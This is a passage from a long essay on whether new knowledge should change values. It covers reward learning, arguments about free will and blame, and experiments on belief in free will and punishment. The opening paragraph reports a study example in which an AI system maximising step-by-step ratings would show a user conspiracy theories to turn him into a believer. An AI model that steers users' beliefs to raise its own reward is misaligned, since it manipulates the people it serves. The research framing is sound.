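Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, reject that assumption. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob rates being shown one at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he then rates each further one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will therefore convert him if at least three steps remain. A system that uses only his initial ratings will leave him alone, but if he had started as a believer, it would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgment counts, and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. The structure of the problem doesn't determine the right choice, because the same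 numbers could describe someone who hates exercise until they take it up.

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that people learn about their values. When someone says "I thought I wanted X, but then I tried it", they are describing a belief about their values that turned out false. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the brain's reward signals are evidence for such beliefs. In their example, someone tastes escamoles, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. Then the person hears that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgust, and lowers the estimate. News that they are healthy raises it again without any reward signal, because the person already values health. Finally, the person reflects that people have a built-in aversion to eating insects, which would cause disgust whatever they valued. This partly reverses the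 earlier downgrade. Statisticians call this explaining away, and it is a normal part of reasoning about evidence.

This suggests an answer to the case of Bob. If exposure to conspiracy theories would make almost anyone approve of them, his later approval is poor evidence about what he values. But to explain a reward away, one must already have a view of which causes count as one's values and which as interference. The escamoles eater treats the aversion to insects as interference. Someone else might regard disgust as part of who they are, and one can't tell from the reward signal alone which of them is right.

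The way people talk shows that they have beliefs about their values, but not that those beliefs describe anything real. Wentworth and Lorell themselves mention in a footnote that someone can have beliefs about where a dog is even if the dog doesn't exist, and Carlsmith, among others, doubts that there is a determinate self for beliefs about values to describe. As with the urn, one person's history cannot settle whether there is a fixed fact about their values, but comparing people might. Researchers could tell some people that escamoles are ant larvae before they taste them and tell others afterwards, making sure that everyone tastes them. If the two groups still valued escamoles differently once they had the same knowledge and experience, that would count against the view that they were all weighing evidence about a fixed fact.

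## Learning that actions have mechanical causes: should blame survive?

People usually resent a driver who knocks them off a bicycle on purpose and forgive one whose brakes failed. Blame depends on beliefs about why someone acted, so a better world model could change it. Some philosophers and scientists think that physics or brain science should lead people to give up blame in a demanding sense, which the philosopher Derk Pereboom calls "basic desert" in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*. In this sense, a person who knowingly does wrong deserves blame for that reason alone, whether or not blaming them does any good.

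### Determinism and mechanism

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument, best known from his 1983 book *An Essay on Free Will*, tries to show that if determinism is true, nobody has a choice about anything. Take someone who orders soup instead of salad. Let P be a complete description of the world long before anyone was born, L the laws of nature, and S the statement that this person orders soup. Write Np for "p is true, and no one ever had any choice about whether p". The argument then goes as follows:

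1. N(if P, then if L, then S). Determinism makes this a necessary truth, and no one has a choice about necessary truths.
2. NP, because no one has a choice about the distant past.
3. N(if L, then S), from 1 and 2.
4. NL, because no one has a choice about the laws of nature.
5. NS, from 3 and 4.

Lines 3 and 5 use the rule that if no one has a choice about p, and no one has a choice about whether p leads to q, then no one has a choice about q. Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample in 1996. Suppose no one tossed a particular coin, though someone could have. No one had a choice about whether it failed to land heads, because no one can make a coin land heads at will, and the same goes for tails. The rule implies that no one had a choice about whether it landed on neither side, but someone could have changed that by tossing it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and read Np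 more strictly, to mean that nothing anyone could have done might have made p false.

On the stricter reading, much of the dispute is about line 4. David Lewis argued in 1981 that a person in a deterministic world could still have ordered salad. If they had, one of the actual laws would have failed slightly just beforehand, but the person would not have broken it, whereas they would break a law by throwing a stone faster than light. Philosophers still disagree about whether this is a real ability.

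If physics is indeterministic, line 1 is false and the argument does not apply. Greene and Cohen (2004) argue in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything* that this does not rescue free will. If the past, the laws and random subatomic events together determine what the diner orders, the diner has no more control over the random events than over the past. So the threat to blame can come from mechanism, the view that physical processes in the brain account for every choice, with or without an element of chance.

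Conversely, physicists could prove determinism without learning anything about how people choose. Brain science might show that conscious deliberation has little effect on what people do, which would matter even to those who see no threat in determinism. The article *Mechanical Choices* quotes the neuroscientist David Eagleman, who holds both that neural networks outside awareness drive people's actions and that their choices are predetermined. He concludes that criminals should always be treated as unable to have acted otherwise. But unconscious influence probably varies from one decision to another, so evidence of it might excuse some people and not others. If predetermination excuses anyone, it excuses people who plan carefully as much as those who lash out.

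### Professor Plum's four cases

Compatibilists think that people can be responsible for their actions even if determinism is true. They look for responsibility in how a person decides. Their main proposals require that the person's desires match what they want to desire, that different reasons would have led them to act differently, that the act is in character, and that they can take moral considerations into account. Pereboom's four-case argument, from his 2001 book *Living without Free Will*, describes a man who meets all of these conditions. Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He often reasons selfishly but not always, and no irresistible desire drives him. Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, quotes the cases in full. They differ in where Plum's selfish reasoning comes from:

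| Case | Source of the selfish reasoning | Why the change from the previous case should not matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists induce it with radio-like technology as he deliberates | |
| 2 | Neuroscientists made him and programmed him in advance | They control the outcome just as surely from a distance in time |
| 3 | His home and community trained him when he was too young to resist | Training works like programming, spread out over years |
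| 4 | He grew up normally in a deterministic world | Causes beyond his control still produce the murder |

Pereboom expects readers to feel that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters, so Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. In Case 4 Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world, so if he is not responsible, nobody in such a world is.

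The step from Case 3 to Case 4 needs the most defence, because it removes everyone who shaped Plum on purpose. Perhaps readers excuse him in the earlier cases only because other people manipulate him. Pereboom replies with a further case, in which a machine that arose by chance, without a designer, does to Plum exactly what the neuroscientists did. If Plum still seems blameless, their intentions were not what excused him. Pereboom adds that the best explanation of all these verdicts is that deterministic causes beyond Plum's control produced his act, which is also true in Case 4. Matheson thinks the machine case is enough by itself and the appeal to the best explanation is unnecessary. The argument then depends heavily on the machine case, and a reader who is less sure that Plum is blameless once the neuroscientists are gone can reasonably follow it no further.

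The argument resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, although a single grain is not a heap. If responsibility comes in degrees, small differences can add up. On a scale from 0 to 1, Plum might have 0 in Case 1, 0.3 in Case 2, 0.6 in Case 3 and 0.9 in Case 4. Pereboom therefore needs to claim that neighbouring cases do not differ in responsibility at all, not just that they differ little. This is easy to miss when the verdict is yes or no, because if no single step turns a "no" into a "yes", all four cases must get the same answer. But anyone who prefers the graded view has to say what grows from case to case, since Plum is equally selfish and equally responsive to reasons in all four.

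### How strange can the first case be?

In Case 1, Plum has to be clearly blameless but still an agent, and it is hard to make him both. In the 2001 version, the neuroscientists directly produce his every state from moment to moment. According to Matheson, Demetriou's *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument* objects that Plum's earlier mental states then no longer cause his later ones, so he is not really acting when White dies. Philosophers call this a soft-line reply because it finds a relevant difference between the manipulated Plum and the ordinary one.

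Matheson answers that the neuroscientists could start the selfish reasoning, monitor it, and add a push only when Plum seems likely to change his mind, much as a friend might badger someone to do what they have already agreed to do. Plum's own states would still help to cause his decision. Starting the reasoning would interrupt whatever he was thinking, but so would the sound of a window being smashed, and that wouldn't stop him from being an agent.

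Pereboom instead weakened the manipulation. In his newer Case 1, the neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum's reasoning more selfish just before he thinks about killing White. Bad news and disgusting smells can also make people behave worse without stopping them from being agents. To show that Plum does not act on an irresistible impulse, Pereboom supposes that the neuroscientists induce exactly 15 units of egoism, the amount they calculate will guarantee the murder. If Plum had just received a surprisingly large pay rise, the murder would have required 16 units, so he would have spared White. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias suggested that readers might excuse Plum because they assume the neuroscientists would have pushed harder if he had been kinder. Pereboom therefore adds that their equipment cannot produce more than 15 units.

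Each of these changes makes the button more like ordinary bad news. Pereboom accepts that we commonly hold people responsible for behaving badly after their team loses. Matheson compares the button to a motivational poster and finds little in the newer case to excuse Plum. Pereboom could reply that in a deterministic world people aren't responsible for what they do after either the button or the lost match, but the argument is meant to convince readers who don't already believe that. The newer Case 1 fits better into a series of small changes, but it is a weaker starting point because it is less clear that Plum isn't responsible.

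### Starting from the ordinary murderer

In *A hard-line reply to Pereboom's four-case manipulation argument* (2008), Michael McKenna accepts that the cases have no relevant difference, but he argues from Case 4 back to Case 1. As Matheson explains it, McKenna starts by saying it is not clear that Plum, an ordinary killer in a deterministic world, lacks responsibility in Case 4. If the cases are alike, it is not clear that he lacks it in Case 1 either, and readers should put less trust in their first reaction to his manipulation by neuroscientists. The reply is hard-line because it accepts that even a manipulated Plum may be responsible. Matheson sees no reason why compatibilists could not start with the firmer view that Plum is responsible in Case 4.

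Two readers could therefore know the same four stories, accept the same links between them and end up with opposite views, depending on which verdict they settled first. This path dependence arises only if readers treat their first verdict as fixed. If the links hold, the reactions to Case 1 and Case 4 are both evidence about one question, and a reader can weigh them together. Suppose someone's reaction to Case 1 favours "not responsible" by 9 to 1, and their reaction to Case 4 favours "responsible" by 4 to 1. If they start from even odds and treat the reactions as independent evidence, they reach 9 to 4 for "not responsible", or about 69%, whichever case they read first. The conflict between the reactions is also some evidence against the links, which supports the soft line.

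The same calculation suggests a problem for McKenna's cautious version. If being undecided about Case 4 counts as even odds, it leaves the 9 to 1 odds from Case 1 unchanged. To do better, McKenna has to show that the reaction to Case 1 is unreliable.

Pereboom thinks the reaction to Case 4 is less reliable. Most people come to the debate already assuming that wrongdoers deserve blame, and he thinks they don't face up to what causal determination implies. The neuroscientists help because they make the causes hard to ignore. He recommends that everyone start as neutrally as they can, without giving special weight to ordinary cases. He thinks the argument is most likely to persuade people who are new to the subject, but says that it is "not rationally coercive" and that a compatibilist who reacts differently is not irrational. Defenders of the hard line can reply that people have practice in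 judging ordinary cases, and that a short story about radio control makes it easy to forget that Plum has reasons of his own.

Matheson, a compatibilist, judges Plum responsible in Case 4 but does not extend that judgment to the original Case 1, where the manipulation seems too troubling. He has no principle that separates the two cases and says compatibilists still need one. His reactions may reflect a real difference that nobody has yet described, or just a dislike of sinister neuroscientists, and it is hard to tell which from the reactions alone.

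### Strawson's case for leaving resentment alone

The four-case argument rests on the assumption that blame must be justified by some fact about an act's origins. P. F. Strawson rejects that assumption in *Freedom and Resentment* (1963). He begins with resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings, which he calls reactive attitudes because they are reactions to the good or ill will people show one another. A careless friend and a malicious stranger may cause the same pain by treading on someone's hand, but the stranger's act provokes a kind of resentment that the friend's does not.

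According to Strawson, people withhold resentment in two main ways. They may accept an excuse, such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed", which shows that the injury did not express ill will. Or they may stop seeing the other person as someone to have an ordinary relationship with, for example because that person is a small child or is delusional. They then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and treat the person as someone to manage, cure or train. Determinism gives no general reason for either response, because it does not imply that every injury is an accident and cannot imply that everyone is abnormal.

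Strawson adds that human beings could not take the objective attitude to everyone all the time, even if some theory recommended it. If they could choose, he says, the rational choice would depend on what human life would gain or lose, not on whether determinism is true. He points out that people who think determinism would make it rational to give up attitudes such as resentment have never managed to explain how its falsity would make it rational to keep them. McKenna and Russell, in *Perspectives on P.F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment"*, quote a later book in which he says that people's natural commitment to social life protects these attitudes from arguments that they are unjustified.

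Even if nobody can give up all of these attitudes, people might be able to give up some of them. Pereboom asks them to drop resentment and indignation, but not love or friendship. Strawson also allows people to criticise their attitudes from within the general framework, and one can read Pereboom's four-case argument as criticism of this kind. Pereboom starts from an excuse that people already accept and asks whether the reason for it applies to everyone.

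Strawson could answer that people soften toward a wrongdoer because he is incapable of ordinary relationships, and that Plum is capable of them. This would commit Strawson to blaming Plum in Case 4 and probably in Case 2. Case 1 is less clear, because Strawson says that people resent someone less for acts done under post-hypnotic suggestion, when the person "wasn't himself". In the newer Case 1, Plum would not have killed White without the button, whereas in Case 2 he has always been the man the neuroscientists programmed. If "he wasn't himself" is a good excuse, it excuses Plum in Case 1 but not in Case 2, and the argument fails at its first step.

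### Was it him, or his brain?

Neuroscience raises similar questions in court. In *New Neuroscience, Old Problems* (2004), the legal scholar Stephen Morse argues that it does not threaten the law of responsibility. As Greene and Cohen present his view, legal responsibility requires only a general capacity for rational behaviour. Every act has causes in the brain, so a cause excuses someone only if it sufficiently impaired their rationality. Morse calls the view that a cause alone is an excuse "the fundamental psycholegal error".

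Greene and Cohen agree that this is what the law says but doubt that it is what most people care about. They imagine Mr Puppet, a man whose genes and upbringing were chosen by scientists to produce a criminal. The scientists' method succeeds 95% of the time, and Mr Puppet commits murder during a drug deal. He is as rational as any other murderer, so the law convicts him, but he seems to deserve pity more than condemnation. Greene and Cohen argue that the scientists' intentions are irrelevant and that genes and environment shape everyone just as thoroughly. They expect neuroscience to persuade people whom philosophy has not. People might one day watch a film of their own neurons as they choose between soup and salad, with the neurons favouring soup in red and those favouring salad in blue, and see the moment when one group prevails. Greene and Cohen predict that jurors used to such films will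 lose interest in what a defendant truly deserves and will want punishment only for its benefits, such as deterrence.

This prediction seems to violate continuity, because Greene and Cohen say the change will not require crucial new facts or clever new arguments. Their explanation is that most people, including many who call themselves materialists, intuitively picture a mind that causes actions without itself having physical causes. If so, neuroscience would greatly change the world model people actually use, even if philosophers learned little from it.

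In *Determined* (2023), the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky uses history to argue that people should give up all blame. Europeans once took epileptic seizures as signs of dealing with demons, and twentieth-century psychiatrists blamed schizophrenia on cold mothers. In both cases, people stopped blaming those involved as they learned about the mechanisms. Sapolsky also challenges his opponents to find a neuron whose activity does not depend on its biological past. The history is encouraging, but Morse could accept both examples. A seizure is not a choice, and the mothers did not cause the illness, so ordinary standards would not blame either group. Neither case shows that people should excuse a deliberate act once they understand how the brain produced it.

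The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that people who ask whether it was "him or his brain" define the self so narrowly that everything with a cause seems to lie outside it. Greene and Cohen also say that there is no "him" apart from the brain, genes and upbringing. But if the brain is the person, "my brain did it" seems to mean "I did it", which is not an excuse. For Dennett, the free will worth wanting is the ability to foresee outcomes, weigh reasons and learn from mistakes, and the brain's mechanisms produce this ability. Greene and Cohen concede that Mr Puppet is free in this sense. They insist that he still lacks another kind of freedom that matters to the law, because people want to punish those who truly deserve it, and they stop seeing someone as deserving punishment once the causes of the act are vivid enough.

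### Corrected facts or new values?

A person whose goal is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, and who then learns that nobody deserves punishment, could keep that goal and stop punishing people. Greene and Cohen mention this option but think it unreasonable. They recommend punishing for the sake of future welfare instead. Welfare is a different final value from desert, but it need not be a new one, since most people already care about it. Once the new facts remove desert as a reason to punish, this existing value can provide the reason.

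Pereboom gives more guidance on replacing the old terms. He thinks that if determinism leaves people no real alternatives, it is false to say that someone ought not to have done what they did. He still allows "you ought not to do such things" as a recommendation for the future. He proposes to call an act wrong when its value ranks so low among the person's options that others would be justified in protesting it, mainly to protect people, improve character or repair relationships. Dana Nelkin questions whether friendship can survive without obligations. Pereboom answers that friends can have commitments and can protest when one of them is about to break a commitment, which he calls a "near functional equivalent".

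These proposals are translations in the sense used for the robot and its corridor. They preserve most of what "wrong" and "ought" did in the old world model, but drop the demand that offenders suffer because they deserve to. The facts about causation don't require these particular translations. Someone could agree with Pereboom about the causes of action and still keep the old link between "wrong" and obligation, in which case no action would be wrong.

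Manuel Vargas, in *Building Better Beings* (2013), separates what people believe about responsibility from what they ought to believe. He thinks that ordinary thinking includes a belief in choices that determinism would rule out, and that people should drop this belief. They should keep praising and blaming, however, because these practices help people become more sensitive to moral reasons. Medicine did something similar when it kept the concept of death and changed the criterion. Shaun Nichols likewise thinks that the ordinary view of choice is mistaken, but argued in 2007 that people may keep resentment, partly because anger at cheats sustains cooperation. People's judgments may already be divided on the matter. *Common Sense Beliefs about the Central Self, Moral Character, and the Brain* cites research by Nichols suggesting that determinism seems to undermine free will in the abstract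 but does not excuse a concrete wrong, such as stealing a wallet. (The next section covers such experiments.)

Partial revision can change blame from a final value to an instrumental one. Someone who used to think that thieves deserve blame, and now blames them because it helps society, may behave much as before but no longer values blame for its own sake. Strawson complained that defenders of blame who appeal only to its usefulness leave out something vital, since blame expresses how people feel about a wrong and is not just a tool for improving behaviour. This complaint applies less to Nichols, because he defends keeping the anger itself. Vargas could reply that blame may be useful even if nobody is thinking of its usefulness while blaming, but this works only if people can forget the justification when they are angry.

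Strawson, Dennett and Morse hold that learning about causes should not change final values at all, because blame was never about uncaused choices. One could test this by asking someone who has given up blame what discovery would bring it back. If Greene and Cohen are right about chance, discovering random events in the brain should not. Some philosophers believe that people themselves can start new chains of causes, so for them blame depends on a fact that might have turned out either way. Someone who cannot name any such fact has not really had a belief about the world corrected. They may have found that their idea of desert was confused from the start, and physics does not determine what they should value in its place.

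## What people do when told that free will is an illusion

Greene and Cohen predicted that people who see how the brain produces choices will lose interest in giving offenders what they deserve. Strawson doubted that any theory could change people in this way. Since 2008, psychologists have tested a small version of the question. They give some people a text arguing against free will and others a neutral text, then ask both groups about blame or punishment, or give them a chance to cheat.

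### Cheating and retribution

Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler ran the first two of these experiments. In the first, some participants read a passage against free will from the biologist Francis Crick's *The Astonishing Hypothesis*, and others read an unrelated passage from the same book. In the second, participants read and thought about a series of statements, which for one group argued against free will. In both, people who read these arguments believed less in free will and cheated more on a test. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, put the effect on cheating in the second experiment at 1.32 standard deviations. If so, the average person in the group given the arguments against free will cheated more than about 90% of the comparison group.

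Other researchers have struggled to repeat this result. The Open Science Collaboration, which repeated 100 prominent findings in psychology, did not find the effect in 2015. Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026), in *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, cite two later papers and describe the effects on behaviour as fragile. Cheating is also an indirect measure of values, since someone who has found an excuse may cheat while still thinking it wrong.

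Attitudes to punishment are closer to the question. Shariff, Greene (who made the prediction with Cohen) and colleagues reported four studies of them in *Free Will and Punishment* (2014). The first was an online survey of 244 Americans. For each standard deviation of stronger belief in free will, support for retribution, which is punishment because the offender deserves it, was about 0.24 standard deviations higher. Belief in free will did not predict support for punishment that aims at good consequences, such as deterrence.

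46 students read either Crick's passage against free will or a neutral one, and then sentenced a fictional man who had beaten someone to death. In the story, a treatment had made him almost certain not to reoffend, and more prison would deter nobody else. The only reason left for a longer sentence was that he deserved it, so the sentence length is a fairly good measure of blame as a final value. Students who had read Crick's passage chose about five years on average and the others about ten, a difference of 0.82 standard deviations.

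In a third study, 88 students read popular science articles. One group read about brain scans that separate people's movements from their sense of intending them, and the other about nuclear power and headache remedies. Neither set of articles mentioned free will. The neuroscience readers gave an offender shorter sentences, by 0.45 standard deviations, and rated his blame at 5.48 out of 7, compared with 6.03 in the other group.

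The fourth study comes closest to ordinary learning. Students in a ten-week neuroscience course sentenced the offender on the first and last days of class. Their average sentence fell from 3.41 to 2.91 on a seven-step scale, while the average in a geography class fell from 3.32 to 3.08. Shariff and colleagues report that only the first drop was significant, but the relevant comparison is between the two drops, and that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.64). Students who felt they had learned most about the brain reduced their sentences more, but their grades did not predict the change.

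### Did the offender have a choice?

Monroe and colleagues ran larger experiments and found nothing similar. In the first, 1,080 people online rewrote 15 statements in their own words, either against free will or about neutral science. Agreement with "I have free will" averaged 67 out of 100 in the anti-free-will group and 83 in the neutral group. Some participants then had the chance to steal up to a dollar from another worker, while others judged or fined a worker who had stolen 80 cents. The groups differed by at most 0.13 standard deviations on stealing, blame and fines, and no difference was significant. These results make an effect as large as 0.45 standard deviations unlikely, but they would not reveal an effect of 0.1.

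The researchers then approached 275 people at a beach in Rhode Island and gave most of them one of six short challenges to free will, based on things such as genes, brain scans and a supercomputer. None of the challenges changed how much people blamed a wrongdoer in a story. Across all conditions, 92% said it was certainly correct that the wrongdoer had the capacity to choose.

This suggested an explanation, which Monroe and colleagues tested on 191 students. The students watched a video of a woman taking ten dollars from her partner in a game. In one version she chose the amount, and in the other a die decided it. Whether she had a choice accounted for 27% of the variation in how much the students blamed her. Whether they had read an argument against free will accounted for about 1%, which was not significant.

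People in these experiments seem to ask whether the person they are judging had a choice, and a general claim about brains does not change their answer. This is roughly what one would expect from Strawson's account of excuses. The results also suggest that many people could lower their rating of "free will" on a questionnaire without changing the part of their world model that their blame depends on.

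### Pooling 145 experiments

The best overall evidence is a 2022 meta-analysis, which statistically combined 145 experiments that tried to change belief in free will or determinism. Fifty had been published, and the researchers obtained the other 95 by writing to colleagues and mailing lists. Including unpublished experiments matters because published ones are a biased sample. The table gives the main results in standard deviations. A positive number means that people exposed to the case against free will showed more of the outcome.

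| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect | 95% interval | After correction for small-study bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 | −0.31 to −0.33 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Antisocial behaviour and attitudes | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 | 0 |
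| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | 0 |

The texts do reduce belief in free will, though not by much. The average person who had read against free will believed in it less than about 61% of the comparison group did. The effect was 0.18 for reading a text alone and 0.79 for a text combined with statements. The texts also lowered belief in a mind or soul separate from the body, by 0.29, and slightly raised belief in fate. An experimenter who finds a change in behaviour therefore cannot be sure which of these beliefs produced it.

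The corrections in the last column are for publication bias. Journals prefer significant results, and a small experiment reaches significance only if its effect happens to be large. So if small experiments show big effects and large ones show none, small experiments that found no effect probably went unpublished. The researchers found this pattern for all four behavioural outcomes (antisocial behaviour, cheating, conformity and punishment). To correct for it, they fitted a line relating each experiment's effect to its imprecision, and used the line to estimate the effect that a perfectly precise experiment would show. The estimate was zero for all four outcomes.

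They caution that the correction is unreliable with as few as six or nine experiments, but other checks point the same way. The effect on antisocial behaviour was 0.50 in published experiments and a non-significant 0.15 in unpublished ones. The unpublished experiments do not seem to have been worse, since they had slightly more participants on average and more often used a validated questionnaire. The effect was also no larger in the experiments that had demonstrably changed belief.

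The researchers also examined 49 significant results across all outcomes, from gratitude to self-control. They checked whether very small p-values were more common than borderline ones, as expected if the effects were real. They found some sign of this, but it disappeared when they removed the strongest result. They concluded that the evidence for consequences is insufficient, which is weaker than saying that there are none. The interval for punishment still includes a reduction of up to about a third of a standard deviation.

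The search for experiments ended in August 2019, and some newer results are positive. Walton and colleagues report that in a separate 2026 experiment, undermining belief in free will made people more forgiving of themselves and others without making them hold anyone less accountable. Andrade, Gamboa and Campo-Redondo (2026), in *Free will and trolley dilemmas*, ran three experiments in Venezuela with 88 students each. Half of the students read and summarised an adapted passage from Crick, and half did the same with a neutral text on the brain. Each experiment then posed one dilemma:

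| Dilemma | Would act, after reading against free will | Would act, after neutral text | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a lever so that a trolley kills one person instead of five | 33 of 44 | 41 of 44 | 0.04 |
| Push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley and save five | 7 of 44 | 9 of 44 | 0.78 |
| Save a drowning child at the cost of expensive shoes | 38 of 44 | 44 of 44 | 0.03 |

Andrade and colleagues suggest that doubting free will makes people passive without making them more willing to harm. This is plausible, because someone who confuses determinism with fate might think that nothing they do matters. That would be a mistake about the effects of their actions, not a change in what they value. But the results depend on eight students in one experiment and six in another, and neither would remain significant after the usual correction for running three tests, which requires a p-value below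 about 0.017. The researchers also did not check whether the passage changed anyone's belief in free will. Many small experiments in this field have failed to replicate, so these findings should carry little weight until someone repeats them.

### Why surveys find a link

In repeated surveys, people who believe more strongly in free will are more punitive. Walton and colleagues asked 8,917 people in 44 countries how much punishment someone deserved for ten everyday wrongs, such as keeping extra change or driving away after denting a parked car. Within countries, people whose belief in free will was one standard deviation stronger chose punishments averaging 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale. The association held after the researchers controlled for age, gender, religion and politics, although the importance of religion was a stronger predictor, at 0.18. Countries with stronger average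 belief were also more punitive. However, the researchers warn that scores may not mean quite the same thing in different countries, and average belief did not predict a country's support for the death penalty.

In *Exploring Free Will Beliefs and Attitudes Towards Punishment*, Solum, Stephenson and colleagues (2026) compared 98 Norwegians, 115 Swedes and 115 Britons, choosing these countries because Norway and Sweden emphasise rehabilitation more than Britain does. Participants read about a healthcare worker who murders an elderly man after an argument over a card game. Britons favoured the harshest punishment and Norwegians the mildest. Britons also scored higher than Norwegians on belief in free will, 23.7 to 21.3, but the three countries did not differ reliably on belief in determinism.

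Belief in free will probably explains little of the difference in severity between Britons and Norwegians. Each extra point on the free will scale went with only 0.04 more on the seven-point severity scale, so the two groups' 2.4-point gap in belief corresponds to about a tenth of a point in severity. When Solum and colleagues told participants to suppose that a fully effective programme had rehabilitated the murderer, stronger believers in free will were still more likely to choose the maximum punishment over immediate release.

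These surveys are compatible with the meta-analysis, although they appear to contradict it. Suppose that the link in the survey by Shariff and colleagues is entirely causal, so that lowering belief by one standard deviation lowers support for retribution by 0.24 standard deviations. A typical text lowers belief by 0.29 standard deviations, so it should lower support for retribution by 0.24 × 0.29, or about 0.07 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect. Experiments in the meta-analysis averaged about 90, too few to distinguish it from zero.

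Small changes in how people think about human action have produced at most small changes in how much they want to punish. We would expect this if values change smoothly, but also if blame doesn't depend on belief in free will. The large effects in early studies fit neither explanation well. In a pretest, the Crick passage that Shariff and colleagues used lowered belief in free will by about 0.35 standard deviations. For it to shorten recommended prison sentences by 0.82 standard deviations, attitudes toward punishment would have to be about ten times as sensitive to that belief as they were in the same paper's survey.

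The survey link between believing in free will and wanting to punish may also not be causal, or may run in the opposite direction. A strict upbringing, for example, could teach both. People who want to punish might also come to believe in free will because it justifies punishment, in which case weakening the belief would not make them want to punish less.

### Adjusting free will to keep responsibility

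Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019), in *Forget the Folk*, argue for this reverse direction. They think people want to hold one another responsible and adjust their idea of free will to allow it. In one of their seven studies, 106 students read that people have free will, then read a passage describing the universe as either deterministic or not. The students were then asked whether prior causes could still make all behaviour inevitable if people have free will and can be morally responsible. Of those who had just read about determinism, 44% said yes, against 21% of the others. Clark and colleagues think the students who read about determinism relaxed their idea of what free will requires to defend moral responsibility.

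Another study gave 370 students one of two accounts of free will and asked whether it was enough for moral responsibility. For the account that fits determinism, 34% said yes when the question was about people in general. The share rose to 42% for a man who murdered his wife and 55% for a man who gave 90% of his salary to a children's cancer centre. The general pattern held for both accounts, although Clark and colleagues had expected it mainly for the account that fits determinism.

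One of the studies, by Clark and colleagues, tested the effect of order directly. They gave 356 students the same two arguments, one for determinism and one for free will, and asked whether free will could exist if determinism was true. When the arguments used a robbery as their example, 42.5% of those with a definite answer called the two compatible if they had read about free will first, but only 22% if they had read about determinism first. When the example was a man eating pasta, the order made no difference. The robbery result looks like path dependence, but the researchers had predicted the opposite effect. When they repeated the robbery version with 192 students, the gap was about five points and not significant.

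Many participants also misunderstood determinism. In the study of 106 students, only 41% of those who read about it grasped that the same past would always lead to the same decision. The others can hardly have been defending against a threat they had not understood. People's reports about their own reasoning are more telling. In the repeat of the robbery study, the instructions told students to ignore their personal beliefs and consider only whether the arguments were compatible, but over 90% admitted that their belief in free will and responsibility had influenced them at least a little.

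Clark and others claimed in 2014 that thinking about immoral acts strengthens people's general belief in free will. Monroe and Ysidron (2019), in *Not so Motivated After All?*, tried to replicate this three times and dispute it, offering a different explanation based on how people account for behaviour. If the original claim is right, sentencing a murderer before answering questions about free will could have strengthened the belief that participants reported in the three-country survey. Solum and colleagues chose that order to keep the questions from influencing the sentences.

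If people do distort their picture of the world to protect a value, the value will look stable under learning only because they never fully accept the new picture. From the outside, this is hard to distinguish from a sensible translation of the value into the new picture. Someone who reads about determinism and then says that free will only ever meant acting on one's own reasons may have thought the matter through, as Dennett has, or may just want to go on blaming people.

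### Judges and biological explanations

In a 2012 experiment by Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery, described by Shariff and colleagues, judges gave a hypothetical criminal with psychopathy shorter sentences when the description included a biological mechanism for the psychopathy. By contrast, in a 2021 experiment that Walton and colleagues cite, reading a text against free will in general lowered professional criminal judges' belief in free will but did not reduce the punishments they gave.

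The most likely explanation is that the biological account was about a particular offender. The judges may have inferred from it that he had less control than other people, just as the die showed that the woman in the video had no choice. A general argument against free will applies to everyone equally, so it gives no reason to treat one defendant more gently than another. Morse would add that the judges made a mistake if the mechanism added nothing to what they knew about the man's rationality from the diagnosis. Even so, the experiment gives some support to Greene and Cohen's prediction.

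### What a short text cannot show

Most participants in these experiments do not stop believing in free will. In the largest experiment by Monroe and colleagues, people who had rewritten 15 statements against free will still rated their agreement with "I have free will" at 67 out of 100. If people keep blaming others until they are fairly sure that free will is an illusion, and then stop, an experiment that lowers agreement from 83 to 67 would miss that sudden change.

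The change is also short-lived. In the meta-analysis, the effect on belief was 0.38 when researchers measured it straight after the text and 0.21 when participants did another task first. The researchers also point out that beliefs strong enough to guide behaviour are probably the hardest to change with a text, while a belief acquired ten minutes ago is probably too weak to guide much. Whether positive or negative, the result of such an experiment is weak evidence about a person who has gradually become convinced over several years, or about a generation that grows up with brain science.

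A better test would assign people at random to a long course and question them again years later, about particular offenders as well as free will in general. The neuroscience class that Shariff and colleagues studied comes closest to this, but its students chose to take it, and the researchers last questioned them on the final day of the course.

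## Learning that there is no separate self

Some people have lived for years with a changed view of what a human being is. Buddhists teach that the self that seems to last from childhood to old age is an illusion, and that this illusion makes people fear death. The philosopher Derek Parfit reached a similar view by argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and reported that it made his own death seem less bad.

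### Persons and nations

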